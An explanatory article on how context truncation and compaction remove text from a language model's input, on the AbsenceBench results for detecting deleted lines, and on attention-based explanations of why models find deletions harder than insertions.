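# Whether language models notice text missing from their context

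## How earlier text disappears from a model's input

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one, and so do coding agents, which let a model read files and run commands over many steps. The text a model works from is often incomplete. Another program may have shortened a long file, dropped the start of a conversation, or replaced the record of several hours of work with a one-page summary. A model that doesn't notice the loss may break an instruction it no longer has or make up a missing detail. Researchers have begun to test whether models notice such losses, and incidents with deployed systems have made this a practical concern.

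### Tokens, surprisal and the context window

Models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the reply is complete.

The same probabilities give a measure of how unexpected a piece of text was. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

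surprisal(token) = −log₂ p(token | the text before it)

If a model gives a word a probability of 1/8 based on the text before it, the word's surprisal is 3 bits. Deleting some of that earlier text can raise the surprisal of the words after the cut, as when the hero of a story turns up in a city that the remaining text never mentioned. If the text on either side of the cut happens to fit together, surprisal can stay about the same. In both cases, surprisal is a by-product of the model's computation and isn't added to the text the model reads.

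The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in when it produces its next output. In Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation from the company that makes Claude, everything in a request counts toward the limit: instructions, messages, documents, the results of tools, and the reply itself. So does the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. As of November 2026 the window holds a million tokens for Anthropic's newer models and 200,000 for the rest. (What a model learned in training is a separate matter. This morning's conversation is not in there.)

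A language model doesn't remember what was said a minute ago, at least not in the way a person would, though people who chat with one tend to suppose it does. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and a University of Cambridge course notebook, *Keeping track of information*, teaches students that they must carry over anything the model will need later. In practice, this is done by the harness, the program around a model that assembles its input, runs its tools and selects what to keep. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the term for the company's own coding agent.

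Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), an engineering note on a coding agent named Pi, describes the sequence of requests sent to the model. The first request contains a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), some files, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's first message. If the model responds by asking for a file, the harness reads the file, appends the contents and sends everything again. When the user types a second message, the harness includes the entire first exchange before it, because the model can "remember" the conversation only by being sent it again.

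Some services hide this from the developer. OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers so that the developer's program sends only the newest message, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input. Providers also cache the unchanged opening of a conversation to save computation, though Anthropic points out that cached text still takes up room in the window. So if the harness leaves a message out, the next call runs as though that message had never existed, except for any traces of it in later messages.

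In an invented conversation of six turns, with each message counted as one turn, Ana is using a shopping assistant. In turn 1 she writes that she is cooking for eight on Saturday, that one guest is allergic to peanuts, and that she wants to see the final list before anything goes to the shop. In turn 2 the model acknowledges this and proposes green curry, rice and a mango salad. In turn 3 Ana asks for a shopping list for those dishes, for eight people, and in turn 4 the model gives her one. In turn 5 she asks for something crunchy on the salad and adds that a Friday delivery would suit her. Turn 6 will be the model's reply, and the harness must assemble the input for it. The window holds 400 tokens and the harness keeps 100 of them free for the reply, which leaves 300 for the input. The system prompt and the first five turns total 390 tokens, 90 too many.

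### Truncation and clearing

Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs call its models, now returns an error if the input exceeds the context window. According to an older version of Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company introduced this error with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and before that the API silently truncated over-long requests. Truncation means cutting off the beginning, middle or end of a text so that the rest fits a limit. OpenAI lets developers choose between the two. *Module*, a reference page for its Ruby library, lists a default setting under which an over-long request fails, and an "auto" setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation. Chat applications can also remove messages on a rolling basis, starting with the oldest.

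If Ana's assistant works this way, the harness removes turn 1, which leaves 320 tokens. That is still too many, so it also removes turn 2, which leaves 230. The model now receives the system prompt, a request for a shopping list, the list, and a request for something crunchy on the salad. This looks like a complete conversation. Crushed peanuts are an ordinary topping for a mango salad, and nothing in the input gives the model a reason to avoid them or to delay placing the order.

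*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) calls this method "semantically blind". It removes text by age alone, so in a coding session it may discard the step that defined a variable the agent is still using. The user may have no sign that text is missing either. A reply in the *Conversations API* thread on OpenAI's developer forum explains that the stored messages all stay in place, whatever the model receives, so Ana can still scroll up and see "peanuts" on her screen.

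Harnesses also shorten single items, typically a long file or the output of a command. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, long capped command output at 256 lines or 10 KiB, whichever was smaller. According to *Agents Don't Paginate* (Vaughan, 2026), it kept the start and end of the output and discarded the middle. An August 2025 change in a public copy of the Codex source code (*codex-rs*, 2025) added a truncation message to such results, which the programmer said was to keep the model from "being confused about incomplete output". Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, attaches a "PARTIAL view" notice to a file that it has cut short. Where it requires the model to read a file before editing it, a partial read does not count.

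Old tool results are also often removed, since an agent that has opened forty files rarely needs the raw text of the first one. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that, by default, starts clearing tool results once the input passes 100,000 tokens. It clears the oldest results first, keeps the three most recent, and replaces each cleared result with a short placeholder indicating that something was there. The model's request for the file normally stays, so the input still shows that the model opened the file and that its contents are gone.

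A model's earlier reasoning can also be removed. Anthropic's API strips the chain of thought from previous turns by default on its older models and keeps it on most newer ones.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces earlier conversation history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. It is now the standard way to keep a long session going, and it has four steps.

Compaction begins when the harness or the provider's server counts tokens and finds that the total has crossed a threshold, often 70 to 90 percent of the window by Semenov and Dorofeev's account. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a manual page for the AI Security Institute's testing software, gives a default of 90 percent. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens, far below the million that the company's newer models can hold. Compaction starts early because accuracy and recall get worse as the input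 grows, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot. Much of the text that compaction removes would therefore still have fitted in the window.

Next, a model writes the summary. By default, Anthropic tells it that the raw history "may not be accessible" afterwards and instructs it to include the state of the work, the next steps and anything else helpful. The version that runs on the developer's own machine has a longer instruction, which also covers user preferences and any promises the model has made. Pi sends the old messages in a separate request, with a different system prompt that calls the model "a context summarization assistant". That request can go to a different model, and Anthropic also lets developers pick a cheaper model to write the summary. The model that reads the summary may never have seen the conversation.

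Products then differ in how they replace the earlier text. Pi keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word, which Earendil puts at 5 to 20 turns, and places the summary in front of them. Anthropic's automatic version drops everything before the summary unless the developer pauses the process and puts recent turns back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer variant that can summarize only the older turns. As of September 2025, Claude Code continued with the summary and the agent's five most recently opened files, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret, so a developer cannot simply open it to check what survived.

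Finally, the model resumes work. In Anthropic's example, a single message of two or three thousand tokens replaces a session of more than fifty exchanges and nearly 100,000 tokens, and the model continues from it "as if it were the original conversation history". The instruction that mentioned the upcoming replacement was part of the replaced history, so it is no longer in the model's input either.

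Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows Claude Code reloading its system prompt, the project's instruction file and its saved notes after compaction. A rule in the project file therefore comes back verbatim, while the same rule typed into the chat remains only if the summary includes it.

Now suppose Ana's harness compacts instead of truncating and keeps only her latest message word for word. The summary might read "dinner for eight on Saturday; menu of green curry, rice and mango salad; one guest has a food allergy; shopping list complete; next step, finalize the order." The model receives the system prompt, that summary, and turn 5.

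| Part of the input | Full history (tokens) | After truncation | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Turn 1: dinner, peanut allergy, wish to see the list first | 70 | – | – |
| Turn 2: proposed menu | 90 | – | – |
| Summary of turns 1 to 4 | – | – | 60 |
| Turn 3: request for a shopping list | 30 | 30 | – |
| Turn 4: shopping list | 120 | 120 | – |
| Turn 5: crunchy topping, Friday delivery | 30 | 30 | 30 |
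| Total | 390 | 230 | 140 |

The summary drops "peanuts" from turn 1 but keeps "allergy", so a careful model could ask Ana which food she meant. Her wish to see the list first is missing entirely, and "finalize the order" even suggests the opposite. A better summary would have kept both details, but only experiments can show how often real summaries do. Semenov and Dorofeev, who are proposing a rival method, write that errors in a summary "are not detectable from the compacted context alone". That seems right about the wish to see the list but too strong about the allergy, where the summary's vague wording shows that a detail is missing.

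### Kinds of gap, and three questions to ask about them

A gap is a place in the model's input from which a person or program has removed text. The gap is marked if some text in the input indicates the removal, and unmarked if nothing does. The placeholder for a cleared tool result marks its gap, while the gap in Ana's truncated conversation is unmarked. Compaction tends to fall in between, because a recognizable summary implies that a longer history existed but doesn't show which items were left out. The distinction matters when interpreting any experiment, because a model that repeats a notice it has just read has not found the gap by itself.

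It also matters whether the model has the original to compare with. An experimenter can give the model both a complete document and a shortened copy, then ask it to compare them and find what is missing. Ana's assistant has only the shortened copy. An agent working on files often falls between these two cases, because it can open the file again, but only if something prompts it to.

Once those conditions are fixed, three questions remain that are easy to confuse. The first is detection, or whether the model can tell an input with a gap from an intact one when asked. A fair test must include intact texts, because a model that always answers "yes, something is missing" has not detected anything. The second is whether anything inside the model registers the gap, regardless of what the model then writes. Surprisal might jump at the cut, or the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it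 computes on the way to an output) might differ consistently from those for intact text. The third is reporting, or whether the model mentions the gap unprompted while doing another task. A model could register a gap internally and continue writing smoothly without mentioning it. It could also warn of missing text out of habit, even if nothing inside it tracks the cut.

Suppose Ana, after the truncation, asks which food her guest has to avoid. The model might say it doesn't have that information, which is abstention. It might confidently answer "shellfish", which is confabulation, a fluent but false account given with no sign that the speaker knows it is false. Or it might tell her that she never mentioned an allergy. That is true of the model's input but false of the conversation, and the model can't tell from the input alone whether an allergy was never mentioned or the mention was removed.

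## AbsenceBench: finding deleted lines with the original at hand

Ana's assistant had only the shortened conversation. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an easier task by including both the complete text and the shortened one in the input. Models that could find one odd sentence in a book-length text often failed to list the lines missing from a poem.

### The needle test and its reverse

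AbsenceBench reverses the popular needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. In that test, an experimenter hides one out-of-place sentence in a long text, such as a sentence about sandwiches in a collection of essays about startups, and asks a question that only this sentence answers. By 2025 the best models passed the test on inputs of a million tokens or more. Even Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small open-weight model, had a perfect score at the lengths that AbsenceBench uses.

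Fu and colleagues randomly deleted about 10 percent of a document's elements, usually lines. They then gave the model the original and the shortened version and asked it to list exactly what was missing. For poems, the prompt presents the user as a student practicing recitation. It gives the complete poem, then the recitation, then the question "What lines did I miss?"

The documents come from three domains:

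- The poems are from a collection based on Project Gutenberg, cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines.
- The number sequences are synthetic. Each has a fixed step of 1, 4, 7 or 13 and runs upward, downward or in random order, with one number per line.
- The code changes are pull requests, which are proposed edits to a shared codebase, from the 20 GitHub repositories with the most of them. Each comes as a diff, a listing of the added and removed lines with some unchanged lines around them for context. Fu and colleagues deleted only added or removed lines, and only ones that occurred once in the diff.

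In the code version, the user is a developer who has edited a project's history and wants to check that a merge still contains every change. People already give models similar work.

AbsenceBench has 4,302 items. The average document is 2,700 tokens long, and the average input is 5,000 because it includes both the original and the version with lines deleted. This is a small fraction of these models' context windows.

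The task requires no understanding of the text, because both versions keep the same order and a program can compare them side by side to find the missing lines. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) sort tasks by how fast the necessary work grows with the amount of text. They put a task modeled on AbsenceBench in their easiest class, since doubling the text only doubles the number of comparisons. They also built a harder variant in which both versions are shuffled. A solver may then have to check every passage against every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. Fu and colleagues tested only the ordered task.

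### Precision, recall and F1

A model can fail at this task by overlooking lines that are missing or by naming lines that aren't. Recall is the share of the missing lines that the model names. Precision is the share of the lines it names that really are missing. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a recitation lacks 10 lines and the model names 12, 8 of them correctly. Its recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and its precision is 8/12, or about 0.67. Its F1 score is about 0.73.

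Needle tests usually measure only recall. On AbsenceBench, a model could score 100 percent on recall just by copying out the whole original, which would name every missing line. Fu and colleagues therefore used micro-F1, a version of F1 that pools the counts from all the items in a domain before calculating the score. A line counts as named only if it appears exactly in the answer.

Copying the whole original as the answer also gives a useful baseline. If a tenth of the lines were deleted, this produces a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.1, for an F1 of about 0.18, so a model could score 18 percent without comparing the two texts.

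### Scores in 2025

Fu and colleagues ran two of the 14 models both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The scores are F1 in percent.

| Model | Thinking | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | yes | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | yes | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
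| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | no | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | no | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 | 63.6 |
| o3-mini | yes | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Grok-3-mini-Beta | yes | 40.7 | 56.3 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o | no | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 32.1 | 57.7 | 31.6 | 40.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | no | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 |
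| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | no | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | no | 19.0 | 45.4 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 26.1 | 18.5 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | no | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

These scores are from early 2025, and every model in the table now has successors. The headline result in *Absence Bench*, the version of the paper published at NeurIPS that year, is the same 69.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

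Scores differ widely between domains, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to solving the number sequences but did badly on code. In some of the sequences, a model could find the missing number without looking at the original. In 117, 125, 129, 133, for example, the step of 4 shows that 121 is missing. This shortcut doesn't work for sequences in random order, and Fu and colleagues report one combined score for all three orders, so it is hard to say how much it helped.

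Every model did poorly on code changes, with none of the 16 scores above 40 percent. Repeating every changed line would score 18 percent. Mixtral's 17.3 is close to that, though it may have reached its score in some other way.

Fu and colleagues report a relative gain of 7.9 percent from thinking. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose by roughly five points, from about 65 without thinking to about 70 with it. On poems, Claude's score fell slightly, from 73.5 to 72.7. Fu and colleagues calculated no error bars and ran no significance tests because repeated runs would have cost too much, so a drop that small could be noise.

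This gain required about 8,000 extra tokens of thinking per item, more than the average input contains. Gemini wrote 5.7 tokens of reasoning for every token of the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing the document out again, perhaps several times, to find the missing lines. If so, the method suits short deletions that leave an exact line to match, and it would be slow on a long file. Thinking did not guarantee a good result, since DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B both reason at length and finished near the bottom.

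### The insertion control

To check whether models are just bad at comparing two long documents, Fu and colleagues gave three models the opposite task. They inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems and code changes, about as many as they had deleted before, and asked the models which lines were extra.

| Task (F1 in percent) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
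|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted lines, poems | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Deleted lines, poems | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Inserted lines, code changes | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Deleted lines, code changes | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |

All three models found almost every insertion in the poems and scored at least 86.2 percent on code. They scored an average of 56.9 percentage points lower on deletions. (Fu and colleagues write "56.9%", but the number is the mean of the six differences in points.) Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism causes the difference, and scores rose when they marked each gap with a placeholder.

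The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because a model could find the inserted lines without consulting the original. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem, and the prompt specified that the extra lines had to do with Harry Potter characters. A deleted line leaves no such clue, so some of the 56.9 points may reflect how conspicuous the insertions were.

On the other hand, the wording of the control made the insertions harder to report. The code prompt in the paper's appendix ends with a question about which changed lines are *missing*, apparently left over from the main task, but the models still named the added lines.

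*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a group that includes three of Fu's co-authors, used less conspicuous insertions. The group wrote new lines to match each type of document, with invented clauses in contracts and invented code in code changes, and also matched the lengths of the lines. On code, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku all stayed near the maximum score for insertions, but Tong and colleagues describe the detection of deletions as "far from ceiling".

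That makes it hard to attribute the difference to the use of Harry Potter. The two tasks still aren't equal, since an invented clause can name a company that appears nowhere else in the contract. But the difference also holds for code, where a model had to pick out one piece of plausible code among many.

### Fewer deletions, longer texts and the order of the prompt

Fu and colleagues also varied the deletion rate, choosing a rate between 0 and 50 percent for each document. The three models they tested had lower F1 scores when fewer lines were removed, most clearly on poems and numbers. The researchers had expected more deletions to make the task harder.

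Their explanation is that a model listing a run of missing lines can copy straight from the original until it reaches a line that wasn't deleted, whereas scattered single deletions force it to stop and search again each time. This may be part of the answer, but long runs are rare when each line has the same independent chance of deletion. The average run is 1.1 lines at a deletion rate of 10 percent and only 2 lines at 50 percent.

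F1 would show the same pattern even if the model's ability did not change. Suppose a poem has 200 lines, and a model catches 90 percent of the missing lines but also wrongly names 5 percent of the lines that are still there. With 20 lines missing, it names 18 of them plus 9 false ones, for an F1 of 0.77. With 80 lines missing, it names 72 plus 6 false ones, and F1 rises to 0.91. The model is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second there are fewer surviving lines for it to name by mistake. Separate figures for precision and recall would show how much of the effect arises this way, but the paper reports only F1.

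The low scores still matter in practice. A summary or edit of a long document is more likely to accidentally drop one important line than half of the lines, and a model's list of missing lines is least reliable when only one is missing.

Scores also fell as inputs got longer, most clearly on poems. There, a straight-line fit between input length and F1 gave an average R² of 0.55 over the three models, meaning that length accounted for a little over half of the variation in scores. The figure was 0.19 for numbers and 0.08 for code. The poems are also the longest documents, averaging 4,700 tokens against 1,500 for numbers and 1,700 for code, which gives length more room to have an effect. Fu and colleagues were surprised that scores already fell with length in inputs shorter than 5,000 tokens, whereas in needle tests, by their account, length makes a difference only above 100,000.

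Training on the task may lessen this. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of 12 tasks in their easiest class, including the one based on AbsenceBench. Its average score over the 12 fell from 0.91 at 2,000 tokens to 0.79 at 32,000. On their harder tasks, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.51.

In the last variation, Fu and colleagues changed the prompt. Normally each document follows a label such as "Here is the complete original poem". They moved these labels to the end, so that the two texts came first with nothing to identify them. Scores on poems fell by 12.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12.1 for Llama 4 Maverick and 6.2 for GPT-4.1-mini. Scores on numbers also fell, by between 0.6 points for Claude and 11.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. Code scores hardly changed, except that GPT-4.1-mini gained 2.5 points. So a prompt that asks a model to check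 a document for omissions should explain what the two texts are before presenting them. These were the only two prompts they tried, and neither contained worked examples.

### Newer models and the 2026 rerun

In May 2026, a rerun with a newer model changed the findings for two of the three domains. The rerun was part of *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a machine-readable format for describing benchmarks and tested whether a coding agent could rebuild a benchmark from such a description. AbsenceBench was one of its five test cases.

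They tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a year earlier as the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran all 3,278 items in the public dataset with two sets of prompts, the original ones from the 2025 paper and more generic ones that the agent wrote from the machine-readable description.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking (2025) | Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | Claude 4 Sonnet, generic prompts |
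|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, F1 | 72.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Numbers, F1 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Code changes, F1 | 40.0 | 44.7 | 23.4 |
| Average of the domains | 69.6 | 81.1 | 74.0 |
| Code changes, precision | – | 28.8 | 13.4 |
| Code changes, recall | – | 99.9 | 92.6 |

Scores on poems and numbers had almost no room to improve. The code score depended heavily on the prompt, and with the generic prompt the newer model did worse than its predecessor had. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two prompts, 41.8 to 47.4 and 21.5 to 25.2, are too far apart for the difference to be explained by which items happened to be chosen.

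Low precision explains the low code scores. With the original prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet named 99.9 percent of the missing lines, but it also named about nine lines per code change that weren't missing. The average change had 3.8 missing lines, and the model listed 13.1. With the generic prompt, it listed 26.1.

So this model could identify lines missing from the code, but it also named lines that weren't missing. Benjelloun and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the prompts to an instruction, found only in the original version, to pay attention to added and removed lines and ignore the context. Without it, the model probably reported context lines as well. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the lines it named were wrong even with the instruction. We don't know whether the 2025 models failed in the same way, because only an F1 score is available for each.

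The near-perfect scores also depended heavily on the procedure. In the first full run, the model stopped following its instructions on long inputs. F1 pooled over all three domains was 71.3 with the original prompts and 58.6 with the generic ones. Benjelloun and colleagues then reran the benchmark in chunks of 80 rows, checked that each chunk came back with the right number of rows in the right order, and repeated some chunks. The pooled scores rose to 96.1 and 91.6. By their account, the checks covered the form of the output and not whether the answers were correct, so the repeats should not have favored right answers. But someone who pastes two versions of a long document into a chat window, without this chunking and checking, may get results closer to the first run.

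(The pooled scores are higher than the averages in the table because pooling gives every missing line equal weight. Poems have by far the most lines, and the model did very well on poems.)

Tong and colleagues' results with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku are less encouraging. They tested contracts, code changes and long lists of math problems, so their results don't contradict the near-perfect scores on poems. Both studies tested code and found the task unsolved there. Tong and colleagues used one generic prompt for every type of document, without the instruction to ignore context lines. Omitting that instruction lowered code scores in the rerun and may have lowered theirs too.

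They mainly studied text with stray spaces inside words, as careless scanning can produce. They inserted a space after the first character in a growing share of the words. On code changes, the F1 of all three models *rose* steadily as that share grew. They think the spaces helped by breaking up long names such as getUserByEmailAndPassword. Some of the difficulty with code therefore seems to come from how it divides into tokens, and would exist with any kind of exact matching. Tokenization can't explain all of the difficulty, since the same models found inserted lines in the same kind of code without much trouble.

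Tong and colleagues tested again whether thinking helps, using contracts. GPT-5.2 consistently did better with thinking, while Gemini 3.0 Flash mostly did not and sometimes did worse. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help Gemini in most conditions either, although those examples, like most of the test documents, had broken-up words.

The frontier models of late 2026 appear to have no published AbsenceBench scores. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place with the 71.2 percent from the original paper. Scores on poems and numbers jumped between two generations of Claude, so today's best models would probably do very well on both. The evidence doesn't support a guess either way for code.

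Fu and colleagues wrote that even if models solved their benchmark, this would not be enough to show that they handle omissions well. The benchmark deliberately tests only surface deletions, where an exact line is gone and a program can check the answer. Someone grading an essay or reviewing a proof must notice a missing argument or piece of evidence, which may not match a line in any original.

Fu and colleagues also gave the model the complete document, told it in the user message that lines might be missing, and asked it to list them. They did not include a separate set of intact documents to check for false alarms, or test whether a model would report a gap unprompted. They acknowledge that users rarely provide such an explicit comparison, and that their scores may therefore overestimate how well models would do in ordinary use.

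## Why deletions are harder to find than insertions

The models that Fu and colleagues tested found almost every line added to a poem but did far worse at finding lines removed from one. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause lies in attention, the operation that relates one part of a model's input to another. The evidence supports a weaker version of their explanation, in which attention makes missing lines hard but not impossible to find. How developers prepare training text may also contribute.

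### How attention works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that carries information from one position in the text to another.

Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The query works like a search term, the key works like a label that queries can match, and the value holds the information that the head passes on if they match. The head compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and a high total indicates a good match.

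Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give the formula that turns these scores into weights. With q, k and v for query, key and value, it comes to

weight(t, i) = exp(qₜ · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ)

output(t) = Σᵢ weight(t, i) × vᵢ

Here t is the position that the head is updating, and the sums run over t and all earlier positions. (Most models also scale the scores by a constant.)

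Suppose an attention head's query scores 6 against one key and 0 against three others. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, softmax gives the matching position a weight of 403/406, or about 0.99. If all four keys score 0, each position gets 0.25. Because the weights always add up to 1, the head has no direct way to indicate that nothing matched, and it returns an average of four irrelevant values.

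### A missing line has no key

Suppose someone gives a model a bakery's five-line closing list, followed by a copy without the third line. To find the gap, the model can look for each line of the full list in the copy. The weights below use the scores from the example above and treat each line as a single token.

| Full list | Copy | Result of the search in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Count the cash | Count the cash | Match, weight 0.99 |
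| Lock the back door | Lock the back door | Match, weight 0.99 |
| Turn off the oven | – | No match, weight 0.25 on each of the four lines |
| Set the alarm | Set the alarm | Match, weight 0.99 |
| Leave by the front | Leave by the front | Match, weight 0.99 |

If the copy had an extra line about Harry Potter, that line would have keys, and a query for out-of-place text could match them directly. The missing line about the oven has no keys in the copy. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that attention therefore has nothing to match, so the model has to find the gap indirectly, by searching the copy for each line of the original and detecting which search fails.

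A model could still detect a failed search if it learned to give some fixed token, such as the first in the input, a moderate score against every query. If that score is 3, the fixed token gets a weight of about 0.05 when a line has a match and 0.83 when it has none, and later layers could use the higher weight as a sign that the search failed.

Friedman and colleagues found that attention can respond to absence. They searched GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, for what they call absence rules. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" makes the word "English" more likely, unless the city is Montreal, so the output depends on Montreal's absence. They found such rules for over a quarter of the features they examined in the first layer. But a rule like this covers one specific thing that the model learned about in training, while on AbsenceBench only the prompt specifies which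 lines to look for.

The order of the two documents may matter as well. The sums in the formula cover only earlier positions, and the full list comes before the copy, so the model's vectors for "Turn off the oven" can't record that the line will be missing. But an inserted line is in the second document, so its tokens can attend to the original, where they have no match, and their keys in later layers can record this.

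If that is part of the problem, putting the shortened copy first should help, because the missing line would then look like an insertion into the second document. Fu and colleagues always put the original first, so they didn't test this.

The copy does contain a clue next to the gap. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the induction head, a circuit of two attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and reads out what followed it. After "Lock the back door" in the copy, this circuit would find the same words in the full list and make "Turn" more likely. The copy continues with "Set" instead, so "Set" has high surprisal. Later layers could use this mismatch to label "Set" as the point where the copy skips ahead, which would give attention a key near the gap even though the missing line has no key in the copy.

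### The placeholder experiment

To test their hypothesis, Fu and colleagues reran three models with a placeholder wherever they had deleted a line from the copy, so that attention had something to match. The placeholder was either a "missing line" tag or a row of ten underscores. The scores are F1 in percent.

| Model | Placeholder | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
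| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | underscores | 85.5 | 97.2 | 61.3 | 81.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "missing line" | 87.4 | 97.7 | 64.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | none | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | underscores | 45.9 | 57.3 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | "missing line" | 50.4 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
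| Llama 4 Maverick | underscores | 53.9 | 73.0 | 36.5 | 54.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | "missing line" | 60.7 | 78.9 | 46.8 | 62.1 |

The tag raised the averages by 16 to 22 points and the underscores by 11 to 14. With the tag, Llama 4 Maverick did about as well as o3-mini had done without it, and o3-mini needed some 9,100 extra tokens of reasoning to get there. (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick have identical code scores with both placeholders, 46.8 and 36.5. That could be a coincidence or a copying error in the paper.)

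On average, the underscores produced about 70 percent of the tag's gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any marker at the gap, although a row of underscores may itself suggest missing text, since people use one for a blank to fill in.

The no-key hypothesis predicts this, but besides supplying a key, a placeholder shows the model where each gap is and how many lines are missing. It also keeps the two texts aligned, so line 40 of the copy still corresponds to line 40 of the original. A better control would put a neutral marker between *all* the lines, which would add keys without revealing the gaps.

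The ordinary copies are already close to that control because they have a line break between every two lines. The line break between "Lock the back door" and "Set the alarm" has a key that every later token can attend to, but models often failed on copies like this. So a key near the gap must also carry the information that something is missing, which the model has to infer when there is no placeholder.

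A harness can mark text it removes, but this doesn't help someone who is checking a finished document for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checker doesn't know where the text is missing.

Even with placeholder tags marking the deletions, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 50.4 on poems and 46.8 on code. The same model had found inserted lines in poems almost perfectly, so it could presumably find the tags too. It probably failed at a later step, where it had to take the line before the tag, find that line in the original, and copy out only the next one. A missing key in the copy can't explain this kind of error, because the text the model needs at that step is all in the original.

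### High scores without placeholders

In the 2026 rerun, Claude 4 Sonnet scored at or near 100 on poems and numbers without any placeholders. Benjelloun and colleagues capped each reply at 4,096 tokens, which is shorter than the average poem in AbsenceBench, so the model usually had no room to copy out the whole poem and compare as it went.

If attention could not represent a missing line at all, training could not have produced these scores. Better training seems the more likely cause, but a change in architecture can't be ruled out because Anthropic doesn't publish the design of its models.

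The errors that remain on code don't fit the hypothesis that models can't attend to gaps either. Such a model should overlook missing lines, but Claude 4 Sonnet named nearly all of them and also listed many lines that weren't missing. A more modest claim is that deletions are harder to find because they take more steps. One good match can be enough to find an inserted line, while finding a missing line requires checking many lines and detecting the one that has no match. Models seem to have learned to find insertions before deletions.

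### Gaps with no original to compare

Without the original, the only evidence of a deletion is in the text around the cut. The amount of evidence depends on how predictable the text was.

If 125 is missing from a number sequence that increases by 4, the sequence might read 117, 121, 129. After 121, a model that has picked up the pattern might give 125 a probability of 0.97 and 129 a probability of 0.01. The surprisal is then 6.6 bits for 129, compared with 0.04 bits for 125. Even a model that has never seen the full sequence can easily detect this gap.

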